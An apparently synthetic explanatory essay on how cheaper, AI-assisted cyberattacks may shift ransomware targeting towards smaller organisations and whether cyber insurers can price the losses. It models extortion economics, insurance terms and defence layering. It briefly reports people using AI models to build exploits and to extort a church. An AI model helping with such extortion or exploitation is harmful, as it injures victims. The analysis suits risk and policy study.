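# Cheaper cyberattacks: who gets targeted, and whether insurers can price the losses

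## How digital extortion and cyber insurance work

Digital extortion is a crime in which attackers break into an organisation's computers and demand money to undo or limit the harm. Its best-known tool is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key the attackers hold. In data-theft extortion, attackers copy confidential files without encrypting them and demand money for not publishing them. Many attackers do both. Cyber insurance covers organisations against the costs of such attacks and of other data breaches and computer failures. It dates from the mid-to-late 1990s, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a study for the Geneva Association, a global association of insurance companies.

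AI tools can now do part of an attacker's work, which makes it cheaper to attack each additional organisation. How extortionists and insurers make their money determines whether this changes whom criminals attack and whether insurers can still price the losses.

### One attack, from entry to payment

In May 2023 three Americans who worked in cybersecurity encrypted the servers of a Florida medical company and stole its data. They demanded about $10 million to unlock the servers and keep the stolen files private. The company paid cryptocurrency worth about $1,274,000, according to the US Justice Department's (2025) indictment of two of the men. They also attacked a drug company, a doctor's office, a drone company and an engineering firm. The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations* reports that those attacks earned them nothing, though photos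 of the doctor's patients ended up on a public leak site. Their payment rate, the share of extorted victims who pay, was therefore one in five.

An attacker first needs a way into the victim's network. Some find their own, while others buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the entry. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian whom a US court sentenced to 81 months in prison, charged up to $1,000 a network plus a percentage of the profits, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. He had at least eight victims, two of whom paid a total of about $1.5 million.

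Once inside, the attackers copy files, encrypt systems, or do both. Copying gives them leverage even over a company with good backups, which can rebuild its systems without the key but can't undo the theft of patient records. The Florida company was buying both the key and a promise not to release the files.

The first demand is negotiable, and victims often hire a specialist firm to handle the talks, which mostly take place on a private website that the attackers run. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau to which financial institutions report suspected ransom payments, analysed 7,395 reports on 4,194 incidents in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025). Among the reports that gave a communication channel, the channel was Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, in 67% and email in 28%. Attackers negotiate in a fairly standard way. *Inside LockBit* (2025),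 a study of a database leaked from the LockBit ransomware group, compared 51 negotiation chats and found the same stages of persuasion recurring.

Attackers bargain better when they know how much a victim can pay, and an insurance policy is a strong clue. Angelo Martino, one of the three men in the Florida case, negotiated for ransomware victims and secretly told the attackers their insurance limits. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator pleads guilty to extortion scheme* describes how he offered $1 million on behalf of a hospitality company. His accomplice, whom he had coached, replied, "Contact your insurance. We know about them also." The company paid nearly $16.5 million. This kind of betrayal is rare, but it shows why victims keep their insurance limits secret.

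Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments in the FinCEN data. The money usually goes to a wallet that the attackers control directly, not one held by an exchange, and they launder it through exchanges afterwards. The attackers' only incentive to keep their side of the deal is that they want future victims to believe them, and some have demanded more money after the first payment.

### Who does the work and how they split the ransom

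The men in the Florida case got their ransomware from ALPHV BlackCat, a group whose software was used against more than 1,000 victims around the world before the group shut down in 2024. Under this arrangement, called ransomware-as-a-service, developers write and update the software and keep the servers and websites running, while affiliates choose the victims and attack them. The group took 20% of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. On $1,274,000, that comes to about $255,000 for the group and $1,019,000 for the affiliates, or about $340,000 for each man before the cost of laundering it.

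Groups compete for affiliates on this split. DragonForce, a newer group, advertises that affiliates keep 80%, compared with 70% in most older programmes, according to *The Ransomware Franchise Wars*, a report by the security company Flare. Bitcoin payments are consistent with these advertisements. *Inside LockBit* traced 19 Bitcoin addresses and found that a small part of each ransom went to long-lived addresses, presumably the group's own, while the rest moved on, probably to the affiliate. Some developers charge a monthly fee or sell a one-time licence, but the most common model is a share of each ransom with nothing to pay up front, according to IBM's *The rise of Ransomware-as-a-Service*.

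Larger groups also have paid staff. Europol's *Ransomware groups business structure*, a one-page chart, shows senior managers and developers at the core, surrounded by testers, recruiters, legal teams and ransom negotiators. Access brokers, hosting companies and money launderers work as outside suppliers.

### Fixed costs and attack cost

An affiliate who pays the developers a share of each ransom owes nothing until a victim pays. The developers have already paid for the software and recover that money only from successful attacks. This is a large part of why people with little money can become attackers. It also makes it easy to confuse fixed costs with attack cost. Fixed costs are what an attacker spends on tools, skills and infrastructure however many organisations it attacks. Attack cost is the additional amount it spends to attack one more.

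Suppose a crew spends $60,000 a year on tools, training and servers. Each attack costs another $2,400, including $440 for access and $1,960 for the crew's time. The access price is close to the real 2026 average of $439, according to Darkweb IQ, a research firm cited by The Record. The other numbers are invented. The average cost per attack is $5,400 if the crew carries out 20 attacks a year and $2,700 if it carries out 200.

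Whether one more attack is worthwhile depends on what it adds to the crew's income and costs, not on either average. If the crew expects $3,000 from the next victim, after allowing for the chance of refusal, the attack is worth making because it adds only $2,400 to the bill. If software does most of the work, so that the crew's time costs $60 a victim, the cost of an attack drops to $500. An organisation that would bring in $600 on average then becomes worth attacking too, even though the $60,000 hasn't changed.

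Cheaper labour should matter far more for targeted attacks than for mass attacks. A mass attack sends the same message or program to thousands of organisations with little extra effort for each, so the cost per victim was close to zero long before AI. A targeted attack needs separate work for every victim.

### What a cyber policy pays for

The ransom is only part of what an attack costs the victim, and many victims who pay no ransom still face a large loss. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware in the past year, found that the median payment had fallen while the average cost of recovery had risen.

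A hypothetical manufacturer with $80 million in yearly revenue buys a cyber policy with a limit of $3 million, the most the insurer will pay, and a retention of $50,000, the part of any loss that the manufacturer must bear first. An attack stops its factory for nine days. The manufacturer spends $500,000 on investigators and on rebuilding its systems, loses $900,000 of income and pays a ransom of $250,000. Insurers call these losses of its own first-party losses. Employees and customers whose data leaked then sue, and a regulator opens an inquiry. Lawyers and settlements for these third-party claims cost another $850,000. The total is $2.5 million, so the manufacturer pays $50,000 and the insurer pays $2.45 million. If the total had been $4 million, the insurer would have paid $3 million and the manufacturer $1 million.

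A policy's wording can reduce these sums. A sublimit sets a lower cap on one kind of loss, such as ransom payments, and an exclusion removes coverage for a stated kind of loss.

Cyber policies normally run for a year. At each renewal the insurer can raise the price, change the wording or refuse to renew, so if it misjudges attackers one year, it can correct the mistake in the next year's policies. For customers, this means cover can become more expensive or narrower just after attacks get worse.

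Small firms often get cyber cover as an add-on to a broader policy. Large companies buy a primary policy, which pays first, and excess policies, which pay above its limit. Add-ons made up 55% of US cyber policies in 2024 but 4% of premiums, while excess policies made up about 3% of policies and 31% of premiums, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Large companies in the United States buy limits of about $120 million on average, and about ten losses a year have exceeded that amount over the past five years, according to Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era*.

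The manufacturer's insurer also buys insurance, from a reinsurer. Under a quota share contract, the reinsurer might take half of the premiums and pay half of every claim, here $1.225 million of the $2.45 million. Under an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only once claims exceed an agreed amount. Cyber insurers passed an estimated 50–65% of worldwide cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, and five reinsurers hold about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market, according to figures cited by the NAIC. If one of the five offered less reinsurance, many insurers would have to sell less cover or charge more for it.

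### How many organisations have cover

Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, projects worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026, about two-thirds of it in North America, and $17.1 billion in 2027. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) uses an estimate of nearly $15 billion for 2025, while Pain and Romanosky estimate around $16 billion for that year. By any of these estimates, cyber insurance is only around 1% of all property and casualty insurance.

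Take-up depends heavily on size. These are Swiss Re's estimates, with the revenue bands that Pain and Romanosky give for North America and Europe:

| Yearly revenue | Share with cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 5–10% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 10–20% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 40–50% |
| Over $1 billion | 60–70% |

The two middle rows cover the mid-market, meaning organisations with about $10 million to $1 billion in revenue. Take-up is several times higher at the top of this range than at the bottom.

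In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 47% of businesses reported some insurance against cyber risks. Most of these had it as part of a wider policy, and only 10% of businesses had a specific cyber policy. That share rose with size, from 8% of micro businesses to 15% of small, 24% of medium and 32% of large ones. More than a fifth of respondents did not know whether they had any cover, even though the survey had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. Cheaper policies alone would not close the gap, because 39% of businesses without insurance were not aware that it existed, while 19% found it too expensive.

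Low take-up also leaves gaps in the evidence. If criminals do move towards smaller organisations, most of the new victims will have no policy, so their losses will never appear in insurers' claims data.

### How insurers measure losses

Insurers split the cost of claims into frequency, the number of claims per policy in a year, and severity, the average cost of a claim. For middle-market customers of the insurer Chubb, frequency in 2025 was just over 5 claims per 100 policies and severity was about $759,000, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). Multiplying the two gives expected claim costs of about $38,000 per policy. Chubb's large customers made roughly 10 claims per 100 policies, and Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) puts their severity at over $4.4 million.

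The loss ratio is claims costs as a share of premiums. For US cyber insurance it was 53% in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). At that ratio, a policy with $38,000 of expected claims would sell for about $72,000, and the difference has to cover staff, brokers, reinsurance and profit. The rate, which is the price of a given amount of cover, has been falling. Insurers usually report it as a change from the previous year.

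This works well as long as claims are independent. An insurer with 10,000 policies like Chubb's middle-market ones should expect about 500 claims a year, and if the claims are independent, the number will be between roughly 460 and 540 in 19 years out of 20. The year's claims cost about $380 million, and premiums bring in about $720 million.

Losses don't follow this pattern when they are correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders together because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in software they all use. Suppose one such event hits a fifth of the 10,000 policyholders and each claim costs the same $759,000. The insurer owes about $1.5 billion, more than twice its premiums for the year. The total an insurer could owe from a single event is called its accumulation, and insurers can learn almost nothing about it from a low loss ratio in ordinary years.

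### The two disputes

People disagree about whether cheaper attacks change who gets attacked. One side reasons as the crew did above: once an extra attack costs a few hundred dollars, organisations that were too small to bother with become worth attacking, and few of them have insurance. The other side argues that getting paid has always been a bigger obstacle than breaking in. It takes a victim with money and a reason to hand it over, a negotiation, and a way to launder the proceeds, and cheap software helps much less with those.

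Optimists think that AI mostly means more of the losses insurers already know, which is broadly Swiss Re's view, and that yearly renewal lets insurers correct their prices as claims come in. Pessimists worry about accumulation. If attackers can use one flaw against thousands of policyholders in the same week, past claims are a poor guide to the losses, and raising prices the next year comes too late to cover them. Pain and Romanosky, who want many more firms to buy cyber insurance, accept that some cyber risks are too large or too uncertain for insurers to take on.

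## The case that cheap attacks bring smaller organisations within range

People who expect criminals to turn to smaller organisations start from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. He argued that some people become criminals because they have more to gain or less to lose than others, so he saw no need for a special theory of the criminal character.

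He treated each offence as a gamble. Suppose an offender gains Y, runs a chance s of conviction, and would suffer a punishment as bad as losing F dollars. The expected value of the offence to him is

s·U(Y − F) + (1 − s)·U(Y)

where U measures how much he values a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − s·F, the gain minus the average punishment. Crime should increase when the gain goes up, when conviction becomes less likely or the sentence milder, or when honest work pays less. Cheaper tools count as a rise in the gain, since the offender cares about what he has left after expenses.

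Becker asked how much a society should spend on police and prisons, so he had little to say about how criminals pick their victims. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, took up that question in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He began by asking why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to come to harm in any year, when there were close to two billion of them and many neglected basic precautions.

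Herley's answer depends on the difference in cost between mass attacks and targeted ones. He used the example of a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim, valued at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people. To match the spammer's income, she has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person reached.

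More convincing messages can't close a gap that large. In an experiment that Herley cited, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% fell for a personalised one, 4.5 times the rate. For the spam campaign, the same increase would justify less than three thousandths of a cent in extra spending per message.

"Every attack costs you something," Herley told the workshop where he presented the work, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). A targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth far more than average, which she can do only if wealth is concentrated and she can see who holds it. Wealth is concentrated, since fewer than 2% of Americans own more than the average, but this also means that she ignores nearly everybody.

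Criminals leave most weaknesses alone for the same reason. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio used the example of bank customers who rely on their dog's name for security. Knowing the name may open an occasional account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. A weakness that is easy to use against one person can still go unused, because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average.

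Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Of 76,000 flaws discovered between 2009 and 2018, attackers exploited 4,183, or 5.5%, according to OODA Loop's *Only 5.5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited in the wild* (2019). In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams attributed this kind of restraint to the fixed cost of developing an attack on a new flaw. A crew whose existing method still works has little reason to develop another. They predicted that mass attackers would mostly use one flaw per software version, favour flaws that are simple to attack and be slow to take up new ones. Their data on mass attacks, covering two million attack signatures, fitted all three predictions.

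If cost is what kept most people safe, a fall in cost removes the protection even when nobody's defences have got worse.

### The targeting rule

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put the attacker's condition in one line: the average gain, counted over failed attacks as well as successful ones, must exceed the cost. In extortion the average gain has a simple form. The attackers get in with probability p. Once they are in, the victim pays with probability q, and the payment is v. Every other outcome brings in nothing. The average gain is therefore p·q·v, and with c as the attack cost, an attack is worthwhile when

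p·q·v > c

Dividing both sides by p·q gives the smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile, which is c/(p·q).

Suppose p is 5% and q is 25%. One attack in 80 then ends in a payment, so each payment has to cover the cost of 80 attacks. At $5,000 an attack, the crew needs victims who can pay at least $400,000. At $50 an attack, it needs victims who can pay at least $4,000. If the cost of an attack instead fell from $2,400 to $500, the smallest worthwhile payment would fall from $192,000 to $40,000.

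How many more victims this brings within range depends on how many organisations there are of each size. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the number of organisations able to pay more than any amount v falls in proportion to 1/v, so that ten times as many can pay $10,000 as $100,000, and that none can pay more than $40 million. It also assumes that 990 organisations can pay between $400,000 and $40 million, and that criminals attack every worthwhile target once.

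| | Attack cost $5,000 | Attack cost $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worthwhile payment | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Worthwhile targets | 990 | 99,990 |
| Break-ins | 50 | 5,000 |
| Victims who pay | 12 | 1,250 |
| Average payment | $1.9 million | $37,000 |
| Criminals' gross income | $23 million | $46 million |
| Criminals' spending on attacks | $5 million | $5 million |

When the smallest worthwhile payment falls from $400,000 to $4,000, the number of worthwhile targets rises about 100 times, but gross income only doubles. Each tenfold step down in size adds ten times as many organisations as the step before, each able to pay a tenth as much, so every step adds the same gross income. Going from $40 million down to $400,000 takes two steps, and going down to $4,000 takes four. Gross income is proportional to the natural logarithm of the ratio of $40 million to the smallest worthwhile payment,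 and that logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

The change is much larger for the victims than for the criminals. Break-ins rise from 50 to 5,000, and most of the organisations affected have to rebuild their systems without having paid a ransom. Total ransom income would be a poor measure of this shift. Better signs would be a larger number of small victims and a sharp fall in the average payment.

### Which assumptions matter

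The doubling of income depends heavily on the 1/v assumption. If the number of organisations falls more slowly with size, in proportion to 1 over the square root of v, the same cut in attack cost produces 11 times as many targets and raises income by 10%. If it falls faster, in proportion to 1 over v to the power of 1.5, there are 1,000 times as many targets and income rises 11-fold. In all three cases the number of targets grows much more than income does, but the incentive to attack the new targets ranges from negligible to very large.

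The example also assumes that p and q are the same for every organisation. Small organisations may be easier to break into, which would lower the smallest worthwhile payment further, or they may pay less often, which would raise it. If only 5% of small victims paid, a crew with an attack cost of $50 would need $20,000 from each one that paid, instead of $4,000. And c has to include the cost of any work after the break-in, such as negotiating and laundering, which may not get cheaper.

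A crew's capacity also affects who gets attacked. The 990 large organisations bring in about $23,000 per attack on average, and the 99,000 new, smaller ones about $230. A crew that can manage only 1,000 attacks a year will use them on the large organisations however little each attack costs, because in Becker's terms they are the better use of its time. Small organisations come within range only if software removes the limit on how many attacks a crew can run, or if rival crews have already worked through the large ones. The claim that AI changes who gets attacked therefore depends partly on whether criminals can now run attacks with little of their own attention.

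The targeting rule leaves out Becker's average punishment, which doesn't shrink when software does the work. If the crew treats the risk of prison as equivalent to $500 an attack, cutting the attack cost from $5,000 to $50 lowers the smallest worthwhile payment from $440,000 to $44,000. That is a tenfold drop, compared with a hundredfold drop when punishment is left out.

The last assumption is that attackers can tell who is worth attacking, and Herley thought this was where most schemes fail. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 is worth attacking, and attackers need one attack in 20 to pay off. They then need a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile organisations as among the rest. Such accurate sorting is rare. By the figures Herley cited, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women who have breast cancer as among women who don't.

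Cheap attacks greatly relax this requirement. If the attack cost falls a hundredfold and a successful attack brings in as much as before, the crew needs only one success in 2,000, and the feature only has to be five times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. A test much cruder than a mammogram would do. The constraint Herley considered severe in 2016 was severe because each mistake was expensive, and I think this is the strongest theoretical argument for the view.

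### Scarce labour and late patches

The targeting rule assumes that the cost of attacks falls. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain why they expect this and who would suffer from it. They focus on what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates late.

They concede that neglecting security has been fairly sensible. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most businesses that skipped these measures suffered no serious consequences. Managers who see no attack one year have no reason to raise the security budget the next, and companies tend to spend heavily only after an attack.

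Murphy and Stone argue that many vulnerable companies escaped attack because they far outnumbered the skilled people willing to attack them. Before AI, an attack needed human judgement at most stages, from choosing a target to finding a way around an unfamiliar network. According to research Murphy and Stone cite, developing an attack on a newly found flaw took about three weeks on average. Few people had the training, and many of those who did could earn a comfortable living in ordinary software jobs. The prospect of arrest put off others.

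They then describe three ways AI loosens these limits. Attackers can have software do much of the work during an attack, so one person can run more attacks at once. People without technical training can attempt attacks that used to require it. Attacks also become harder to trace, because investigators rely on human habits such as reusing tools and keeping regular working hours. In Becker's terms, the first lowers the cost of an offence, the second lets in people with worse alternatives, and the third lowers the chance of conviction. The third is especially important because it would reduce the one cost in the targeting rule that automation otherwise leaves unchanged.

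The damage is expected to fall unevenly because some organisations install patches late. A patch is an update that fixes a flaw, but releasing one also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target anyone who hasn't installed it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The credit-reporting agency Equifax learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in software it used, but missed one old system when it installed the fix. Attackers got in that May, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans.

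Delays like these become more dangerous as attackers get faster. Murphy and Stone report that one of them, with help from a 2024 AI model, built working attacks on several serious published flaws within hours. Emma Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the time between a flaw's publication and its use in attacks at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026. At that speed, even a company that takes two weeks to install each update is exposed for about twelve days each time, and two-thirds of UK businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

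The argument about patches is better supported than the argument about labour. Murphy and Stone infer the labour shortage from the gap between the number of vulnerable companies and the number of trained attackers, but the same gap would exist if attackers had time to spare and couldn't turn most break-ins into money. Their example of WannaCry fits the labour argument poorly. It spread by itself, so labour didn't limit it, yet victims paid only about $250,000, roughly a dollar per infected computer. The attackers may not have cared much about the money, though, since investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea and its purpose is still unclear.

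Large organisations can be slow to patch too. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, one of which had warned it years earlier about how it handled patches. If slow patching is what puts an organisation at risk, cheap attacks will reach badly run companies of any size, and a small firm that keeps its systems up to date may be safer than a large one that doesn't.

There is less direct evidence that criminals have moved to smaller victims than some accounts suggest. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* says that small businesses have increasingly become targets as attacks get cheaper. It supports this with a survey in which 60% of small businesses called cyberattacks their biggest threat, but that measures worry rather than attacks. CivAI's stronger example is a case that the AI company Anthropic found, in which someone used its model Claude to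 search for a church's donor records and extort the church. A crew paying $5,000 an attack would have been unlikely to target a church.

### Whether defence gets cheaper too

Everything so far holds p fixed, which assumes that defences don't improve as attackers get new tools. But defenders also have AI, and if it makes break-ins rarer at the same rate as it makes attacks cheaper, the smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile stays the same.

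Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a researcher at Georgetown University, offers a mathematical reason for optimism. Suppose an organisation has n defences, an attacker must get past all of them, and each one fails with probability f. A single attack succeeds with probability f to the power n. If N attackers each try something different, the chance that at least one succeeds is

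L = 1 − (1 − fⁿ)ᴺ

Each added defence multiplies an attack's chance of success by f, while each added attacker provides only one more try. The number of attackers needed to keep the same overall chance of success therefore grows exponentially with the number of defences. The table applies the formula to weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, a rate Lohn uses.

| Number of defences | Chance of a break-in from 1 attack | Chance of a break-in from 100 attacks |
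|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 16 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

An organisation with 16 defences facing 100 attacks is safer than one with 10 defences facing a single attack. The result also applies to the targeting rule. If the attack cost falls from $5,000 to $50, an organisation can keep its old protection by adding six defences of this quality, which would cut p from 5% to 0.05%.

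Lohn gets a similar result for attackers who learn from their failures. Fifteen defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, keep the chance of any break-in below 5% even against 100,000 separate attackers. Doubling the number of defences cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

The top row of the table shows why this is hard to apply to small organisations. An organisation with three defences has a fair chance of surviving one attack and almost none of surviving 100. The formula also assumes that defences fail independently, which is hard to achieve. If one administrator's password can switch off the firewall, the email filter and the backups, they amount to a single defence. Lohn notes that adding defences can slow people's work and cost money. He presents the models as a starting point for debate, and they can't predict whether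 a dental practice will buy six more layers of security.

At an insurance conference in June 2026, an analyst asked Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer and reinsurer Everest Group, about managing cyber risk. Williamson brought up the press coverage of Claude Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sclafane (2026), in *Mythos Myths*, reports that he said attackers and defenders are in the same arms race as before AI, and that "the good guys are holding a lot more of the cards". He argued that the alarming demonstrations involved networks with no defences, that criminals couldn't build such a model themselves, and that Everest and its clients were deploying excellent tools at scale. He expected phishing to get a little easier and AI to improve security as much as it threatened it.

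Williamson is well placed to know what his clients are doing, though he also sells the insurance. His weakest claim is about who can build a model, since, as he acknowledged, criminals can use what others develop. Surnow mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the restrictions, and warns that publicly available and Chinese models also pose a threat. Model tests from early 2026 are also a poor guide to what attackers will have a year later. Williamson's point about his clients is stronger, but it covers only organisations that buy cyber insurance, and few small ones do.

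The usual reply to the optimists is that small organisations adopt defences slowly. Murphy and Stone accept that AI will help defenders write fixes, review code, keep track of their systems and spot intruders, and they expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in monitoring networks. But they argue that a shortage of fixes was never the main problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says that suppliers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9% of the issues it found. The delay comes afterwards, when customers have to install the fix without breaking anything else. Monitoring tools also have to fit each company's mixture of old and new software, which takes staff and money.

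In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed research and reports of attacks. They found that AI was helping defenders detect threats, but that few defenders were using it to sort and fix flaws, the step where organisations that patch late fall behind. They expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, though defenders might benefit more later. This was largely a forecast, because most AI-driven attacks on software then existed only in research settings.

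Limited access to Mythos adds to the gap. Surnow notes that only about 50 organisations could use it in the first two months, and that most users were still large multinationals after Anthropic expanded the number to about 200. Smaller firms might not be able to afford the computing or the staff even if they had access. She concludes that the heaviest losses may fall on small and foreign firms, and suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan these firms' systems for a fee.

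A service of that kind would avoid much of the adoption problem, and part of the service already exists. Cloud providers install patches for their customers, so a small firm that runs its email, accounts and files on a large provider's systems gets much of the benefit of that provider's security without hiring anyone. I think this is the best answer to the claim that small organisations can't keep up.

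It works less well for firms that depend on specialised equipment or old programs. After the 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, some users of industrial control systems and network equipment waited weeks for their suppliers to pass on a simple fix, and those whose suppliers had gone out of business never received it.

Murphy and Stone doubt that those firms could catch up quickly after a wave of attacks, because thousands of organisations would be trying to hire from the same small pool of security specialists at once. Having money doesn't remove the delay either. When attackers broke into Equifax, the company was two years into a plan to modernise its security and had not met several of the plan's main objectives.

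## The case that getting paid, not breaking in, limits attackers

Criminals could break into companies cheaply long before AI, and many had more access than they could use. MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, that a ransomware affiliate may have access to many networks at once and have to choose among them.

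People who take this view conclude that a shortage of ways to break in never protected small organisations. Most of a crew's work comes after the break-in, so if crews are short of time for that work, cheaper attacks mostly give them more break-ins that they can't turn into money.

Much of the evidence comes from Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims. Its figures mostly describe its own clients. Veeam, which sells backup software, owns Coveware, so both companies benefit when firms prepare to refuse ransom demands.

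### The cost of handling each break-in

The targeting rule weighs the attack cost c against the expected payment, and leaves out most of what a crew spends once it is inside. Call that spending h. It includes the hours that negotiation takes, the cost of laundering and some allowance for the risk of arrest. The crew bears it only when an attack succeeds, which happens with probability p, so the average attack costs c + p·h. If a share q of victims pay, and each pays v, an attack is worthwhile when

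p·q·v > c + p·h

and the smallest worthwhile payment is

(c/p + h)/q

The term c/p is the average cost of breaking into one organisation, including failed attempts. At $50 an attack and a 5% success rate, it is $1,000. Suppose h is $2,000, an invented figure equal to 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. The total cost of each break-in is then $3,000. If a quarter of victims pay, each payment has to cover four break-ins, or $12,000. If 2.5% pay, it has to cover 40, or $120,000. The table also covers attack costs of $5,000 and zero.

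| Share of victims who pay | Attack cost $5,000 | Attack cost $50 | Attack cost zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $408,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| 2.5% | $4,080,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |

Making attacks free lowers the smallest worthwhile payment only from $12,000 to $8,000, because handling already accounts for two-thirds of the total cost. The payment rate matters much more. In the previous section's invented population, a crew with an attack cost of $50 and no handling costs had 99,990 worthwhile targets. Raising the handling cost h to $2,000 cuts that to about 33,300, and lowering the payment rate to 2.5% as well cuts it to about 3,300. A crew that paid $5,000 an attack and collected from a quarter of its victims had about 970. So if the attack cost falls a hundredfold and the payment rate falls tenfold, the number of worthwhile targets still rises between three and four times.

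For an affiliate that keeps 80% of each ransom, the $12,000 becomes $15,000.

Handling costs protect organisations from extortion better than from break-ins. Once a crew is inside, it has already spent the money to get there, and it can look at what it has found before spending more. It will pursue only the victims for whom q·v is more than $2,000. If software breaks in indiscriminately, a small firm may still have to clean up after an intrusion that the criminals decided wasn't worth pursuing.

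### CL0P and the vanishing payers

The ransomware group CL0P had very low attack costs years before AI was a concern, so its record is close to a natural experiment. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes five campaigns that followed one plan. The group acquired a flaw, unknown to the supplier, in software that many companies use to store or transfer files. It copied data from as many of those companies as it could and demanded money from each one, without encrypting anything. The flaw behind the first campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, which was a fixed cost, and each additional victim cost very little more.

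| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Payers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none recorded | none recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | no figure | very low, no figure | unknown |

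Between CL0P's Accellion and MOVEit campaigns, the share of victims who paid fell tenfold, but the number of victims rose twenty or thirty times, so MOVEit probably had two or three times as many payers and probably made more money. Coveware thinks CL0P earned tens of millions of dollars from Accellion. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) forecast $75–100 million for MOVEit while the campaign was still under way. CL0P had raised its demands sharply to make up for the refusals.

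These estimates are not entirely consistent. If 50–75 victims paid a total of $75–100 million, they paid an average of $1–2 million each. But in 2023 Coveware wrote of a "small handful" of payers, each paying several times the average ransom of $740,144, which would mean fewer than 50 of them. The 2.5% rate also depends on which victims are counted. The 2,000–3,000 organisations include some that the campaign affected only indirectly, and CL0P may not have approached all of those. If there were about 1,000 direct victims, as Coveware expected that July, 50–75 payers would be 5–7.5% of them, still a steep fall from 20%.

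Mass extortion can still be profitable when few victims pay. In mid-2023, a group willing to attack 2,500 organisations could make money even if 97% of them refused to pay.

The two later campaigns are more troubling for CL0P. Coveware recorded no payments after the Cleo attacks, although its own cases are only a sample. If it had handled 30 of the victims and the true payment rate were still 2.5%, there would have been nearly an even chance that none of them paid. The data in those systems also turned out not to be very sensitive. Oracle's customers were in a much weaker position because they kept commercially sensitive information in the software and generally couldn't work out what CL0P had taken. In 2021, that would have made many of them pay. Yet few opened talks, and the campaign was among the group's worst for both engagement and income.

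Coveware's explanation is that companies have learned how little they get for paying. A firm that pays still has to notify regulators and customers, is about as likely to be sued as one that doesn't, and can't check that the thieves deleted the stolen data. Veeam's *Adverse Cyber Extortion Outcomes Happen More Often Than Victims Are Told* gives two examples. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they found that it still had data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software supplier. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records destroyed, but a separate criminal group then turned out to have samples.

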